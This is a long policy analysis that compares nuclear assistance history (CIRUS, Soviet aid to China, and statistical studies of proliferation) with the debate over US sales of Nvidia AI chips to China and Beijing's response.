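In 1955 Canada agreed to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, and in February 1956 the United States supplied 21 tons of heavy water for it. The reactor was called CIRUS, short for Canada-India Reactor, U.S. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* calls the reactor a turning point for India's weapons ambitions because its design was ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium.

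A reactor of this type makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat output. At 40 megawatts, running 70 per cent of the time, it would make about 9 kilograms a year, slightly more than the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb. The operators could also remove the fuel after a short time, before it built up the heavier forms of plutonium that make a bomb harder to design. Power stations normally leave fuel in for years, so their plutonium is less convenient for weapons, though still usable.

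India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and it gave the United States a similar promise about the heavy water. The IAEA did not yet exist, and neither supplier secured effective inspection. The promises also did not settle whether a nuclear explosion could be peaceful, which was in doubt at the time because the United States was itself studying using nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours. The United States told India in 1970 that it would regard an explosion as a breach, and Canada gave a similar warning in 1971, when CIRUS had already been running for about a decade.

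India made its own natural-uranium fuel for CIRUS and separated the plutonium in a plant at Trombay, near Bombay. The plant, which India had completed in the mid-1960s, used a chemical process that the United States had made public. Neither Canada nor the United States could therefore usefully threaten to withhold further deliveries to CIRUS. Canada's decision to end nuclear co-operation after the 1974 test delayed India's power reactors by several years, but it could not recover the plutonium.

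CIRUS probably affected when India could test more than whether it could. In 1985 India started Dhruva, a larger plutonium-producing reactor that its own engineers had designed. If they would have needed until then to build a plutonium-producing reactor without CIRUS, the Canadian reactor saved India about a decade. The true figure may be smaller, because India might have worked faster with no other source of plutonium, or larger, because Indian engineers learned from running CIRUS.

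### Soviet aid to China

The Soviet Union knew that it was helping China's weapons programme. Its early co-operation was mostly on research, but in October 1957 it secretly promised to help China make nuclear weapons and to provide a sample bomb. According to Kroenig, from 1958 to 1960 it "loaned" China key parts for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou and for plutonium reprocessing at Jiuquan, and trained Chinese technicians. After the 1958 crisis over Taiwan, Moscow feared an American attack on the mainland and wanted China to be better able to deter one.

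The help ended in stages, which is probably why SIPRI dates its end to 1959 and Kroenig's account to 1960. In June 1959 Moscow told Beijing that it would not deliver the sample bomb, and by August 1960 it had withdrawn its advisers. Chinese engineers then had to finish the gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou and get it running without the people who understood it best. The plant produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, about three and a half years after the advisers left, and China exploded its bomb that October.

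Losing the Soviet advisers slowed China, but it already had enough parts and training to continue. China took about six years from the first Soviet deliveries to start its diffusion plant, while France, with much stronger industry, took up to seven years to build and fully start its own at Pierrelatte. China's plutonium work was less advanced when the advisers left, and it did not test a device containing plutonium until the end of 1968.

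China already wanted a bomb when it received Soviet aid, so this case is weak evidence on whether power stations lead peaceful governments to build one. It is better evidence that a supplier can achieve little by cutting off aid partway through. Moscow stopped its aid when relations with Beijing worsened, but by then China needed time more than further deliveries.

### Fuhrmann and Kroenig on foreign assistance

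Individual cases cannot establish how often civil assistance has this effect, so several political scientists have compared countries statistically. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) makes the broadest claim, using a dataset of more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear co-operation signed between 1950 and 2000. It argues that civil help makes a weapons programme cheaper and more likely to succeed, so a government that later feels threatened is more tempted to start one. It finds that countries receiving such help were more likely both to begin weapons programmes and to obtain the bomb, especially if they faced security threats. It also finds that the risk rose even with apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research and power reactors.

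Kroenig instead tests whether the danger lies in sensitive assistance. The study covers 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and records whether each had ever received such help, counting a case only if at least two sources confirmed it. Twelve countries qualified, including Israel, China and Pakistan, three of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons in those years.

Kroenig uses a Cox proportional-hazards model, which estimates how much a factor multiplies a country's risk of acquiring the bomb at any given time. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, democracy and trade, he finds that sensitive assistance raised the risk by 711 per cent, to about eight times the risk without it. The estimate is far from exact, as its standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from a little over twice the risk to about 28 times. Among the 18 countries that had weapons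 programmes, assistance raised the risk by 338 per cent, to a little over four times.

Sensitive assistance often went to countries that wanted a bomb and had a friend willing to help, as China did in 1958. Some of the eightfold difference may therefore reflect the recipients' ambitions, and the smaller result among countries with weapons programmes is consistent with this. When Kroenig matched recipients with similar countries that had received no such help, the estimated effect grew to almost 13 times. But matching can account only for factors researchers have measured, such as wealth and rivalries, and not for secret agreements such as a promise of a sample bomb.

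The finding also depends on very few countries. It remains statistically significant if Kroenig removes China, Israel or Pakistan, but not if he removes any two of them. A country's own industry mattered more than foreign help, since countries that made steel and had substantial electricity capacity were about 31 times as likely to acquire the bomb.

Kroenig separately tested the effect of foreign help with research or power reactors, and the result conflicts with Fuhrmann's. Countries that received such help appeared less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, although the result was statistically significant in only some versions of the model. One possible explanation is that governments accepted the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers help with civil nuclear energy in return for giving up nuclear weapons.

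The dispute continued the following year in *International Security*, which had published Fuhrmann's article. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) collected responses from Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor, and Fuhrmann also took part. If Fuhrmann is right, suppliers should reconsider selling reactors at all, whereas Kroenig's results suggest that they can sell reactors as long as they withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology.

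### Miller on countries with power reactors

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looks at whether countries were operating or building power reactors, rather than at agreements. Twenty-eight countries did so without ever pursuing nuclear weapons. The table compares countries with and without nuclear energy programmes. Every row except the first counts a reactor under construction as an energy programme.

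| Comparison | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, counting only working reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same chance, also counting reactors under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
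| American assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Chance of American sanctions in a given year of a weapons programme | 29% | 8.9% |

The first two rows point in opposite directions because they are based on very few cases. Of the 15 weapons programmes that began between 1954 and 2000, one was in a country with a working power reactor and three more were in countries still building theirs. After controlling for wealth and industry, Miller finds that countries with an energy programme have about 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme, but the difference is not statistically significant. Industrial capacity raises the odds about sevenfold in the same model.

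The comparison of successful programmes is just as easily changed. Miller counts North Korea as having no energy programme, because it hid its early reactors and did not connect them to power lines. If North Korea is counted as having one, the success rates become 50 per cent with an energy programme and about 29 per cent without. These figures are good evidence against the idea that power stations usually lead to bombs, but there are too few cases to establish Miller's conclusion that their overall effect is close to zero, and a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

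Miller thinks that power stations make a bomb technically easier to build but also create political obstacles that offset this. One obstacle is the risk of detection, since foreign purchases, visible sites and inspections give intelligence agencies something to watch. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that a bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign reactor. Iraq instead worked secretly on enrichment, and by the 1991 Gulf War it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon.

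The intelligence figures come from 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries, and they support this argument only in part. The assessments were accurate about as often for countries with an energy programme (37 per cent) as for those without one (33 per cent). Energy programmes mainly changed the direction of the mistakes, because American analysts were more suspicious of countries that had them. That suspicion may have deterred some governments from seeking weapons, but it also put honest buyers at risk of false accusations.

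The other obstacle is the harm sanctions would do. When Taiwanese officials discussed the American demands of 1977, most said Taiwan had to accept them because it would soon rely on American fuel for half its electricity.

In Sweden, such dependence developed against the government's wishes. In the late 1940s Swedish planners meant to generate nuclear power and obtain plutonium for weapons as a by-product. But the heavy water for the country's reactors came from the United States, and military use would have violated the spirit of the two countries' agreement. By 1963 Swedish officials had also concluded that reactors using ordinary water and enriched uranium made more financial sense, and these would require American fuel and American inspections. Miller treats this dependence as a significant reason why Sweden gave up the bomb, though not the only one. India also had American heavy water,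 but its CIRUS reactor supplied no electricity and needed no American fuel.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement arises because Fuhrmann counts nuclear agreements, while Miller counts energy programmes. Fuhrmann's 2012 book *Atomic Assistance* separated the agreements by type and found that those about nuclear energy were also associated with weapons programmes. Miller replies that 24 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed such agreements but never began building a power reactor. Miller lists five of them, Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, as pursuing weapons without an energy programme. These five countries can therefore strengthen Fuhrmann's case, if they signed before their weapons programmes began, and weaken the link between power stations and weapons in Miller's analysis.

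India causes a similar problem for Kroenig. He does not count reactors as sensitive assistance, so India appears in his data as a country that got the bomb without any, although its first device contained plutonium from CIRUS, a reactor that Canada had given it. A test that combines all reactors also cannot distinguish CIRUS, which was unusually well suited to making weapons material, from an inspected power station that runs on imported fuel.

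Fuhrmann's argument requires civil help to come before interest in weapons, but a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civil help. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan began building power reactors after starting weapons programmes. Miller compares the reactors a country had in one year with whether it started a weapons programme in the next. This rules out the simplest cases of reverse causation, but it cannot show whether leaders were already privately planning a weapons programme when they ordered a reactor.

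Trained scientists and a research reactor might encourage a government to start a weapons programme, while finishing one may depend more on enrichment or reprocessing. Kroenig's main test measures only who obtained the bomb, although other tests that counted countries exploring or pursuing one gave similar results. Fuhrmann and Miller each study both starting a programme and obtaining a weapon but still disagree, so the difference in what they count as civil assistance seems more important.

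Kroenig's and Miller's findings are easier to reconcile, because a country can buy a power station without learning to enrich uranium, and the power station gives it something to lose. Fuhrmann's warning still applies most strongly to research reactors, training and broad scientific co-operation, which can pass on skills without making a country's electricity depend on the supplier.

### Selling reactors while withholding enrichment

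The nuclear record supports withholding enrichment and reprocessing technology, although the statistical evidence for doing so is fragile. China, Israel and Pakistan all received help with enrichment or reprocessing and then built bombs, and in each case historians can trace how the help contributed. France, for example, built Israel a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, and let Israeli observers attend its nuclear tests. In less than a decade, Israel went from a small research programme to its first weapon.

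Withholding the technology mainly delays a buyer. Miller cites work by Scott Kemp showing that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build its own centrifuges, and that most countries that did so escaped detection. Selling the reactor can also give a buyer an excuse to acquire what the supplier has refused to sell. India, Pakistan and South Africa all used their energy programmes to justify fuel plants that later supplied their weapons. Another 21 countries have had enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring the bomb, and 15 of them had energy programmes. Civil nuclear power may have helped to bring those 15 closer to a weapon.

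India owned both CIRUS and the American-supplied reactors at Tarapur. It used plutonium from CIRUS in its 1974 test but kept Tarapur, which needed imported fuel, under safeguards. The comparison is imperfect, since India needed Tarapur's plutonium less once it had another source. But it suggests that the type of reactor and the terms of sale can matter as much as whether the supplier withholds enrichment technology.

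Which technology counts as sensitive also depends on which military use the supplier fears. The usual definition concerns bombs, but civil reactor technology can also help a navy. American officials found China using Western design software for naval propulsion. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), Washington also believed that floating nuclear power stations being developed by a Chinese state company might help the Chinese military in the East and South China Seas. Withholding enrichment technology is not enough for a supplier with those worries, because the reactor itself contains the knowledge it wants to protect.

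Miller argued in 2017 that the United States should stop demanding the "gold standard" and discourage enrichment by quieter means. A supplier can do that and still refuse to provide enrichment technology, so Miller's case for selling more reactors does not support the Saudi agreement's possible path to getting that technology from the United States. Kroenig's results are a reason to avoid that path.

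The favourable evidence comes mostly from power reactors that needed regular deliveries of fuel and could not be used to make a weapon without another plant. It is therefore a weaker guide to AI chips, which are themselves productive equipment.

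## The argument for selling older American chips to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay within earlier American export limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in December it agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200. Officials defended the sales much as their predecessors had defended cheap reactor fuel, arguing that customers who can buy good American products have less reason to develop their own.

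### What Lutnick, Sacks and Huang want

In a CNBC interview on 15 July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough that its "developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). The United States would withhold its three best chips and sell China the fourth best. According to Quartz, Lutnick accepted that China was "more than capable of building their own" chips, and wanted to stay one step ahead so that China would keep buying American ones.

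David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, was more concerned with Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips. In an October 2025 television interview carried by Dailymotion, he said he would consider the United States to have won if American technology had about 80 per cent of the world market in five years, and to have lost if Huawei's chips and Chinese models had that share. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had a similar fear and did not want Huawei to have a "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

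Jensen Huang made this argument most fully in April 2026, in a long debate with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Jensen Huang*. Patel was unsure whether the sales were wise and argued against them for the sake of debate. Huang describes AI as a cake with five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He wants American companies to compete for every layer everywhere, and he thinks export controls sacrifice the chip makers to protect the companies that make models. He does not propose selling China everything. That December, he told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that America should always get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country.

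All three have reasons for wanting the sales that are unrelated to China's conduct, and Huang's is the most obvious. Their argument is still worth examining because it depends on claims about software, factories and customers that can be tested against evidence.

### Code written for CUDA

Most AI developers write code in general frameworks such as PyTorch, which use lower-level software to run each calculation on a particular chip. On Nvidia's chips that software is CUDA, which includes libraries for jobs such as multiplying matrices and passing data between chips. Large developers also write their own kernels, the small programs that carry out individual calculations, and have to rewrite them if they change chips.

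Huang gives three reasons why developers choose CUDA. Nvidia has tested it so heavily that when something breaks, the fault is probably in the developer's own code. Several hundred million Nvidia processors are in use, so a program written for one will run on many others. Every large cloud company also rents them out. In *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI* (Hewitt, 2025), Sacks applies this reasoning to China. He argues that its several hundred thousand AI developers would rather stay with Nvidia, but would start writing software for Huawei's chips if Washington forced them to switch.

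This kind of lock-in increases R in the leverage formula, which is the time a buyer needs to replace its supplier. However, China's existing chips would keep running even if sales were cut off.

Patel objected that the biggest developers are already no longer tied to Nvidia. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs. Anthropic runs its Claude models on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's chips. About 60 per cent of Nvidia's revenue comes from five giant cloud companies, all of which can afford to write their own kernels. Patel saw no reason why Chinese companies could not use several kinds of chip as American ones do.

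Huang replied that most of the chips those five companies buy are for their own customers, who want Nvidia. He called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend" and said it accounted for all the growth in TPUs and Trainium. Google and Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic in its early years, and Anthropic used their chips in return. Nvidia was not in a position to do the same at the time, which Huang regrets. This explanation makes Anthropic weaker evidence that switching is easy. But it also shows that a supplier with enough money can get a leading developer to switch, and the Chinese government has plenty of money and a strong motive to do so.

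The two men also disagreed about price. Patel suggested that because Nvidia has a gross margin of about 70 per cent, a rival chip could be a good deal worse and still be worth buying. Huang answered that companies designing custom chips for others have margins of about 65 per cent. On those figures, a chip that costs $30 to make would sell for $100 from Nvidia and about $86 from a custom designer, so the customer would save only 14 per cent. Huang's reply is fair for American buyers, but a Chinese company that fears losing its supply has a reason to switch even if it saves nothing.

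Neither man estimated how much a company would lose by switching away from Nvidia. Huang's best evidence was that an AI company's model often runs twice as fast, and sometimes three times as fast, after Nvidia's engineers help tune the software. A company that left Nvidia could therefore lose a lot of speed until it had engineers who knew the new chip equally well. But these figures come from Nvidia, which sells the chips, and they measure the value of expert tuning, which Huawei can also offer its customers.

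*Back to the Future*, an analysis published by the research firm Rhodium Group soon after the July 2025 decision, found that Nvidia's CUDA was still far easier to use and maintain than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. Rhodium expected Chinese developers to prefer Nvidia for the time being. It also reported that Huawei was working on software to translate CUDA programs to run on its Ascend chips. Huawei had used a similar method with phones. HarmonyOS at first ran Android apps, which gave developers time to write new versions, and in 2024 Huawei launched a system that did without Android. Rhodium thinks the technical problems with AI chips are substantial, but Huawei, Beijing and China's AI companies all have reasons to solve them.

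Switching chips is also proportionally more expensive for small developers. Suppose a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on compute needs 200 engineers for a year, at $500,000 each, to move to another chip. The move costs $100 million, or 5 per cent of one year's compute bill. A start-up that spends $2 million a year and needs four engineers for six months pays $1 million, or half its bill. CUDA is therefore probably much harder to leave for small companies and university researchers than for the large laboratories, whose work would worry Washington most. AI may also lower the cost of switching for everyone. As Patel pointed out, a computer can check whether a new kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs, which makes writing kernels the kind of task that AI systems learn well. Huang said Nvidia already uses a great deal of AI for it.

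Patel also cited Tesla and Apple. Both sold excellent products in China for years, yet Chinese companies came to dominate electric cars and smartphones there. "We are not a car," Huang answered. He argued that a driver can change brands overnight, whereas computing platforms such as x86, the chip design used in most personal computers, have lasted for decades because so much software depends on them. He is right about cars, but phones are a closer comparison because they also depend on developers and apps, and Huawei managed to leave Android. Even x86 has lost customers, including Apple, which began moving its computers to a different design in 2020 with the help of software that translated existing programs.

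However, Huawei left Android after American restrictions cut it off from Google's services, so its example partly supports Sacks, who argues that denial makes a difficult switch worth attempting. This was a problem for his policy in 2025, because the Biden administration had already imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips in October 2022. Rhodium thought that keeping China dependent had been a workable strategy before those controls, but that Chinese companies would now keep investing in alternatives whatever they were allowed to buy.

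### Depriving Huawei of revenue and scale

Sacks's second argument, which he made to Hewitt, is that if Huawei had the Chinese market to itself, it would use the revenue to expand production and then export cheap chips all over the world. China is the second-largest market for chips, and every Nvidia chip sold there would take some of that revenue away from Huawei. Sacks was thinking of 5G mobile networks, where he believes the United States lost to Chinese equipment makers.

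The argument works only if Nvidia's sales replace Huawei's. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an Nvidia chip adds to China's supply without reducing Huawei's sales. Suppose Chinese companies want 2 million AI chips a year, Huawei can make 700,000, and, for simplicity, the two companies' chips are equally good. Nvidia could sell 1.3 million chips before Huawei lost a sale, and those chips would mainly give China more compute.

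Huawei seems to have been in roughly this position, judging by the estimates available when the policy changed. Rhodium cites an internal American government estimate that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Others expected 700,000 or more, because Huawei had used intermediaries to obtain parts illicitly from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. By the time the policy changed, Nvidia had shipped more than 3.6 million of its newest Blackwell chips that year.

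Huang disputes that China is short of chips. He told Patel that Huawei had just had the best year in its history and had shipped "millions" of chips, which seems inconsistent with the 2025 estimates unless he was counting other kinds of chips. He said China also has abundant electricity and empty data centres with power already connected, so its companies can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Patel replied that Chinese founders complain of a shortage of compute.

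Patel also thought Huang was contradicting himself by arguing that Nvidia would beat Huawei because its chips were much better, but also that China would achieve the same things without them. Huang answered that people without a better choice take the one they have. That explains why Huawei's sales grew in Nvidia's absence, but it does not show that China would achieve as much with worse chips. When Patel pressed him, Huang accepted that the sales would provide compute but said "So what?", arguing that the United States would gain from having more developers on its technology.

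Competition could still hurt Huawei without reducing the number of chips it sells. The company might have to cut prices, which would leave less money for research. It would also lose some of the customers whose complaints and bug reports improve a new product. Because Huawei's software is immature, losing that feedback might matter more than losing the money. Both effects are plausible but weaker than the loss of a whole market that Sacks describes. They also depend on Beijing letting Chinese companies choose which chips to buy, and by December 2025 Sacks himself doubted that it would.

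Sacks's argument also assumes that Washington will keep restricting the machines that make advanced chips. Rhodium notes that these restrictions help Nvidia compete with Huawei, whose manufacturing partner needs the machines to expand. Selling chips while withholding the machines resembles American nuclear policy, under which the United States sold fuel but refused to sell enrichment plants. As with enrichment, withholding the machinery probably delays a determined buyer rather than stopping it.

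### Chinese open models and foreign buyers

Huang's most distinctive argument is about customers outside China. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek release many of the best open-weight models. Their engineers design and tune each model for the memory and data speed of the chips they have. If those are Nvidia chips, the model will run best on Nvidia chips, and a company in Indonesia or Kenya that downloads it will buy them. If the engineers tune it for Huawei chips instead, that company has a reason to buy from Huawei. Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first.

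In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), recorded a month earlier, Huang called this probably the most important strategic issue for the American technology industry. He said that half the world's AI researchers come from China and that no country contributes more to open-source software.

Patel doubted that tuning a model for one company's chips would tie users to those chips for long. Because the weights are public, Nvidia's engineers can adapt a Chinese model to Nvidia's chips, or someone can distil it into a version that runs well on them. Huang agreed that Nvidia would do its best, but said the work was considerable and that buyers in poorer countries would judge a model by how well it ran "out of the box". He may be right about small buyers, who have few engineers. But Nvidia could adapt each important Chinese model once and publish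 the tuned version for every customer to download.

They also disagreed about how far Huawei's chips could compete abroad. American and allied controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China, so Patel expected Huawei to be using an old process while Nvidia moved two or three generations ahead. Huang thought that China would advance too, and that manufacturing matters less than people assume. By his account, Nvidia's Blackwell chips were 50 times as good as the previous generation, Hopper, but better transistors improved them by only about 75 per cent. The 50-fold figure refers to energy efficiency in running models, where Nvidia's improvements have been largest. If both figures are right, design and software made the chips about 29 times better (50 divided by 1.75). Huang used this to argue that Huawei could catch up through good design. It is equally a reason to expect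 Nvidia, which has the most experienced designers, to stay ahead even if some models were tuned for Huawei's chips.

Huawei would also need chips to export. As long as it cannot meet demand at home, each chip it sends abroad leaves a Chinese customer short. Nvidia's sales in China could ease that shortage and free some of Huawei's output for the foreign markets that Sacks and Huang want to protect. That would be the opposite of what they intend, though the size of the effect depends on how Beijing divides the chips.

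Even if Huang is right about foreign buyers, his argument does not address the danger Patel had in mind. A few days before they spoke, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company held it back while others repaired their software. Patel asked how the United States would benefit if a Chinese company reached that ability first using Nvidia chips. "It's not good," Huang said. "So let's not let it happen." As safeguards, he proposed that the United States stay ahead and that researchers in the two countries talk.

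### How far behind a trailing chip should be

All the advocates agree that China should not have the newest chips. Sacks told Hewitt that the H200 might once have been a leading chip but was now a lagging one, and that people would always argue about where to draw the line. Lutnick used two standards at once, since "fourth best" is measured against America's best chip and "one step ahead" against China's.

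Selling China America's fourth-best chip can give very different results from selling it a chip one small step ahead of its own. Suppose America's best chip scores 100 on some measure of performance, its fourth best scores 30, and China's best scores 10. The fourth-best chip is far behind America's best but scores three times as high as China's best. A chip one small step ahead of China's would score perhaps 11. In a July 2025 letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) objected that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Huawei could make.

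A month later the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed a stricter version of the dependence strategy. The United States would sell only chips marginally better than the best that China could produce in commercial quantities, and would limit China's total computing power to 10 per cent of America's. The committee thought this would prolong China's dependence while holding back its most advanced AI. The proposal follows the goal of dependence more closely than Lutnick's, because even a slightly better product gives a buyer a reason to keep buying. But a marginal improvement may not outweigh the risk of another American cut-off, so China might not want the chips.

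The limit on total compute matters because older chips in large numbers can do much of the work of newer ones. Huang made this point to argue that export controls were futile. He said that China could put four or ten times as many chips together, and that most current models had been trained on the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. If he is correct, selling only older chips does little to preserve an American lead unless Washington also limits the number sold.

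Rhodium found another problem with any rule that ties exports to Chinese progress. If Washington allows better exports each time Huawei improves, Beijing gains twice from supporting Huawei, because Huawei makes a better chip and China can then buy a better American one. Nuclear suppliers avoided this problem by setting fixed limits, so a country that learned to enrich uranium to 5 per cent did not then qualify to buy it at 20 per cent.

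Advances in software make any such lead less certain. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms as well as more computing power, and that smuggling weakens the controls further. Both make it harder to keep a buyer a fixed distance behind. They can also reduce a supplier's leverage, since a buyer that needs fewer of its chips loses less in a cut-off.

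Chips are also scarce. "We have a shortage of GPUs," Huang told Patel, and he told Stratechery that the industry could not double anything at present. Critics therefore argue that each chip sold to China is one that an American company could have used. Huang answers that American laboratories hear about new chips first and get the first chance to buy them. But he also said that Nvidia generally fills orders on a first-come, first-served basis and never sells to the highest bidder, so a Chinese order could be filled before a later American one unless Nvidia or the government made an exception.

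The number of chips American buyers would lose depends on which part of the supply chain is short. The H200 competes with Nvidia's latest Rubin chips for advanced memory and parts of the packaging process, but not for the same production lines at TSMC, because it uses an older manufacturing process. Huang expects suppliers to clear any such bottleneck within two or three years. The objection would be much weaker after that, but Patel was concerned about those years.

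### Enriched uranium and nuclear weapons

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called chip sales to China "crazy" at Davos in January 2026 and likened them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published later that month, he opposes selling China chips, chip-making tools or data centres. He writes that selling them to spread American technology is like selling North Korea nuclear weapons and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

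The Boeing joke is right that market share doesn't make up for giving an adversary a dangerous capability, but it overstates how much chips resemble warheads. Most AI chips will serve ordinary businesses, and a buyer also needs researchers, data and electricity to produce anything dangerous with them. Amodei's argument about timing is stronger. He thinks China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity and that the most important period for building powerful AI will probably fall within those years. If so, the United States would be giving up an advantage when it mattered most in exchange for influence that might arrive too late to use. Amodei has a commercial interest too, because Chinese laboratories compete with Anthropic.

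Patel put Amodei's comparison to Huang, who called it "lunacy". Patel then offered a milder one, suggesting that AI chips are like enriched uranium because they have both good and bad uses, and "we still don't want to send enriched uranium to other countries". Huang called that analogy "lousy". He said that a chip is not enriched uranium and that China can make its own chips. He argued that Patel's logic would also justify restricting ordinary processors, memory chips or electricity. Patel pointed out that the United States does restrict the technology for making the most advanced memory.

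The United States has exported enriched uranium for most of the nuclear age. It sold reactor fuel to many countries under conditions, while mostly refusing to export enrichment plants.

In the nuclear precedent, suppliers sell a limited form of a dangerous product and control what the buyer does with it, so Patel's example doesn't support a ban on chip sales. Patel would have made a better case for a ban by comparing advanced chips to an enrichment plant.

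The history of nuclear fuel sales could have helped Huang, because it shows that a government can gain influence by selling a product with military uses. But he would have had to explain why chips should be sold with so much less control than reactor fuel was. His remark that China can make its own chips also weakens the argument that sales would keep China dependent on American ones, since the United States lost much of its power over fuel buyers as they found other suppliers.

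Low enrichment is also a more reliable physical barrier than an older chip design. No quantity of 4 per cent enriched uranium will make a bomb unless its owner has a plant to enrich it further or to separate plutonium from the spent fuel. A company with older AI chips, however, can make up for their lower performance by connecting more of them. A chip seller who wanted similar protection would therefore have to control quantity and use as well as quality.

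Sacks rejects the nuclear comparison for another reason. He told Hewitt in December 2025 that it was "highly overstretched", because AI is a consumer technology and anybody can use the best models on a phone. Four months later, Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview, so the public could no longer use all of the best models. Sacks is still right that AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear weapons do, but the same is true of nuclear power.

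### Influence over conduct or a larger market share

When American officials pressed South Korea in 1975, they named the reprocessing plant it had to cancel and the loan it stood to lose. In their public case for selling chips, Lutnick, Sacks and Huang name nothing China would have to do, or stop doing, to keep receiving them. Lutnick wants China to keep buying, Sacks wants American companies to have a larger share of the world market and Huawei a smaller one, and Huang wants developers everywhere to build on American technology.

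The closest thing to a demand concerned rare-earth magnets, which carmakers and arms manufacturers need and which come mostly from China. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Lutnick had told CNBC the renewed chip sales were linked to a trade agreement on the magnets. Rhodium notes that a few weeks before Lutnick's statement, Bessent had told the Senate that the United States would not trade chips for rare earths. If Lutnick was right, the United States did get something for the chips, but it relaxed a chip ban to regain magnet exports that China had restricted first. That is at least as good an example of Chinese leverage over the United States as of American leverage over China, and it put no limit on how China used AI.

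Huang told Patel that American and Chinese researchers should try to agree on what not to use AI for, but he did not suggest making the supply of chips depend on such an agreement. Without that condition, dialogue and chip sales could each go ahead without the other.

Selling for market share is a legitimate aim, but it requires a company to promise reliable supply and avoid any hint of a cut-off, whereas a government that wants influence has to keep the threat of a cut-off believable and say what would trigger it. In the 1970s the United States tried to do both with nuclear fuel, and its stricter conditions made some customers doubt its promises of supply. The advocates of chip sales have so far described the benefits of China's dependence without saying when they would use it. Nobody can estimate V in the leverage formula, the value China places on the forbidden activity, because nobody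 has said which activity is forbidden.

American officials have been much more open about wanting China to be dependent. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Lutnick's talk of addiction offended Chinese leaders and intensified China's effort to move away from foreign chips. After three years of export controls, Beijing already had reason to be wary of relying on American chips. Lutnick's remarks gave it another reason to distrust the offer and set no condition for it to meet.

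## How China responded to the chips it was offered

Many Chinese companies wanted to buy the chips that Washington offered in 2025 and 2026, but their government let in only a small part of what Washington approved. The case that Lutnick, Sacks and Huang made for the sales depended on Chinese companies buying the chips and Huawei losing business.

### The H20 and Beijing's first refusal

The H20 could move data to and from its memory almost as fast as the H200 but had only about 15 per cent of its computing power, so it was good for running finished models and poor for training new ones. The April 2025 ban was a licence requirement, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and parts it could no longer use. After the administration reversed its decision in July, Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the H20 and AMD's MI308,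 according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*.

On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a back door that would let someone track the chip or switch it off. Nvidia said the chip had no back door. The suspicion was understandable, because members of the US Congress had recently proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Such a feature would help a supplier detect smuggling, but it would also give buyers a reason not to use the chips for anything important.

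In August Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker card Nvidia had made for China. By November the government was keeping foreign AI chips out of new state-funded data centres.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025. In the quarter that ended in October, after the United States had lifted its ban, it sold about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. Nvidia blamed the lack of large orders on geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

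Advocates of chip sales could fairly call this a poor test, because the H20 was deliberately weakened and Washington had just shown that it could end the supply overnight. The H200 was not weakened in this way, but Washington could still cut off its supply.

### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that American companies could sell China the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government (JD Supra, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau release that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

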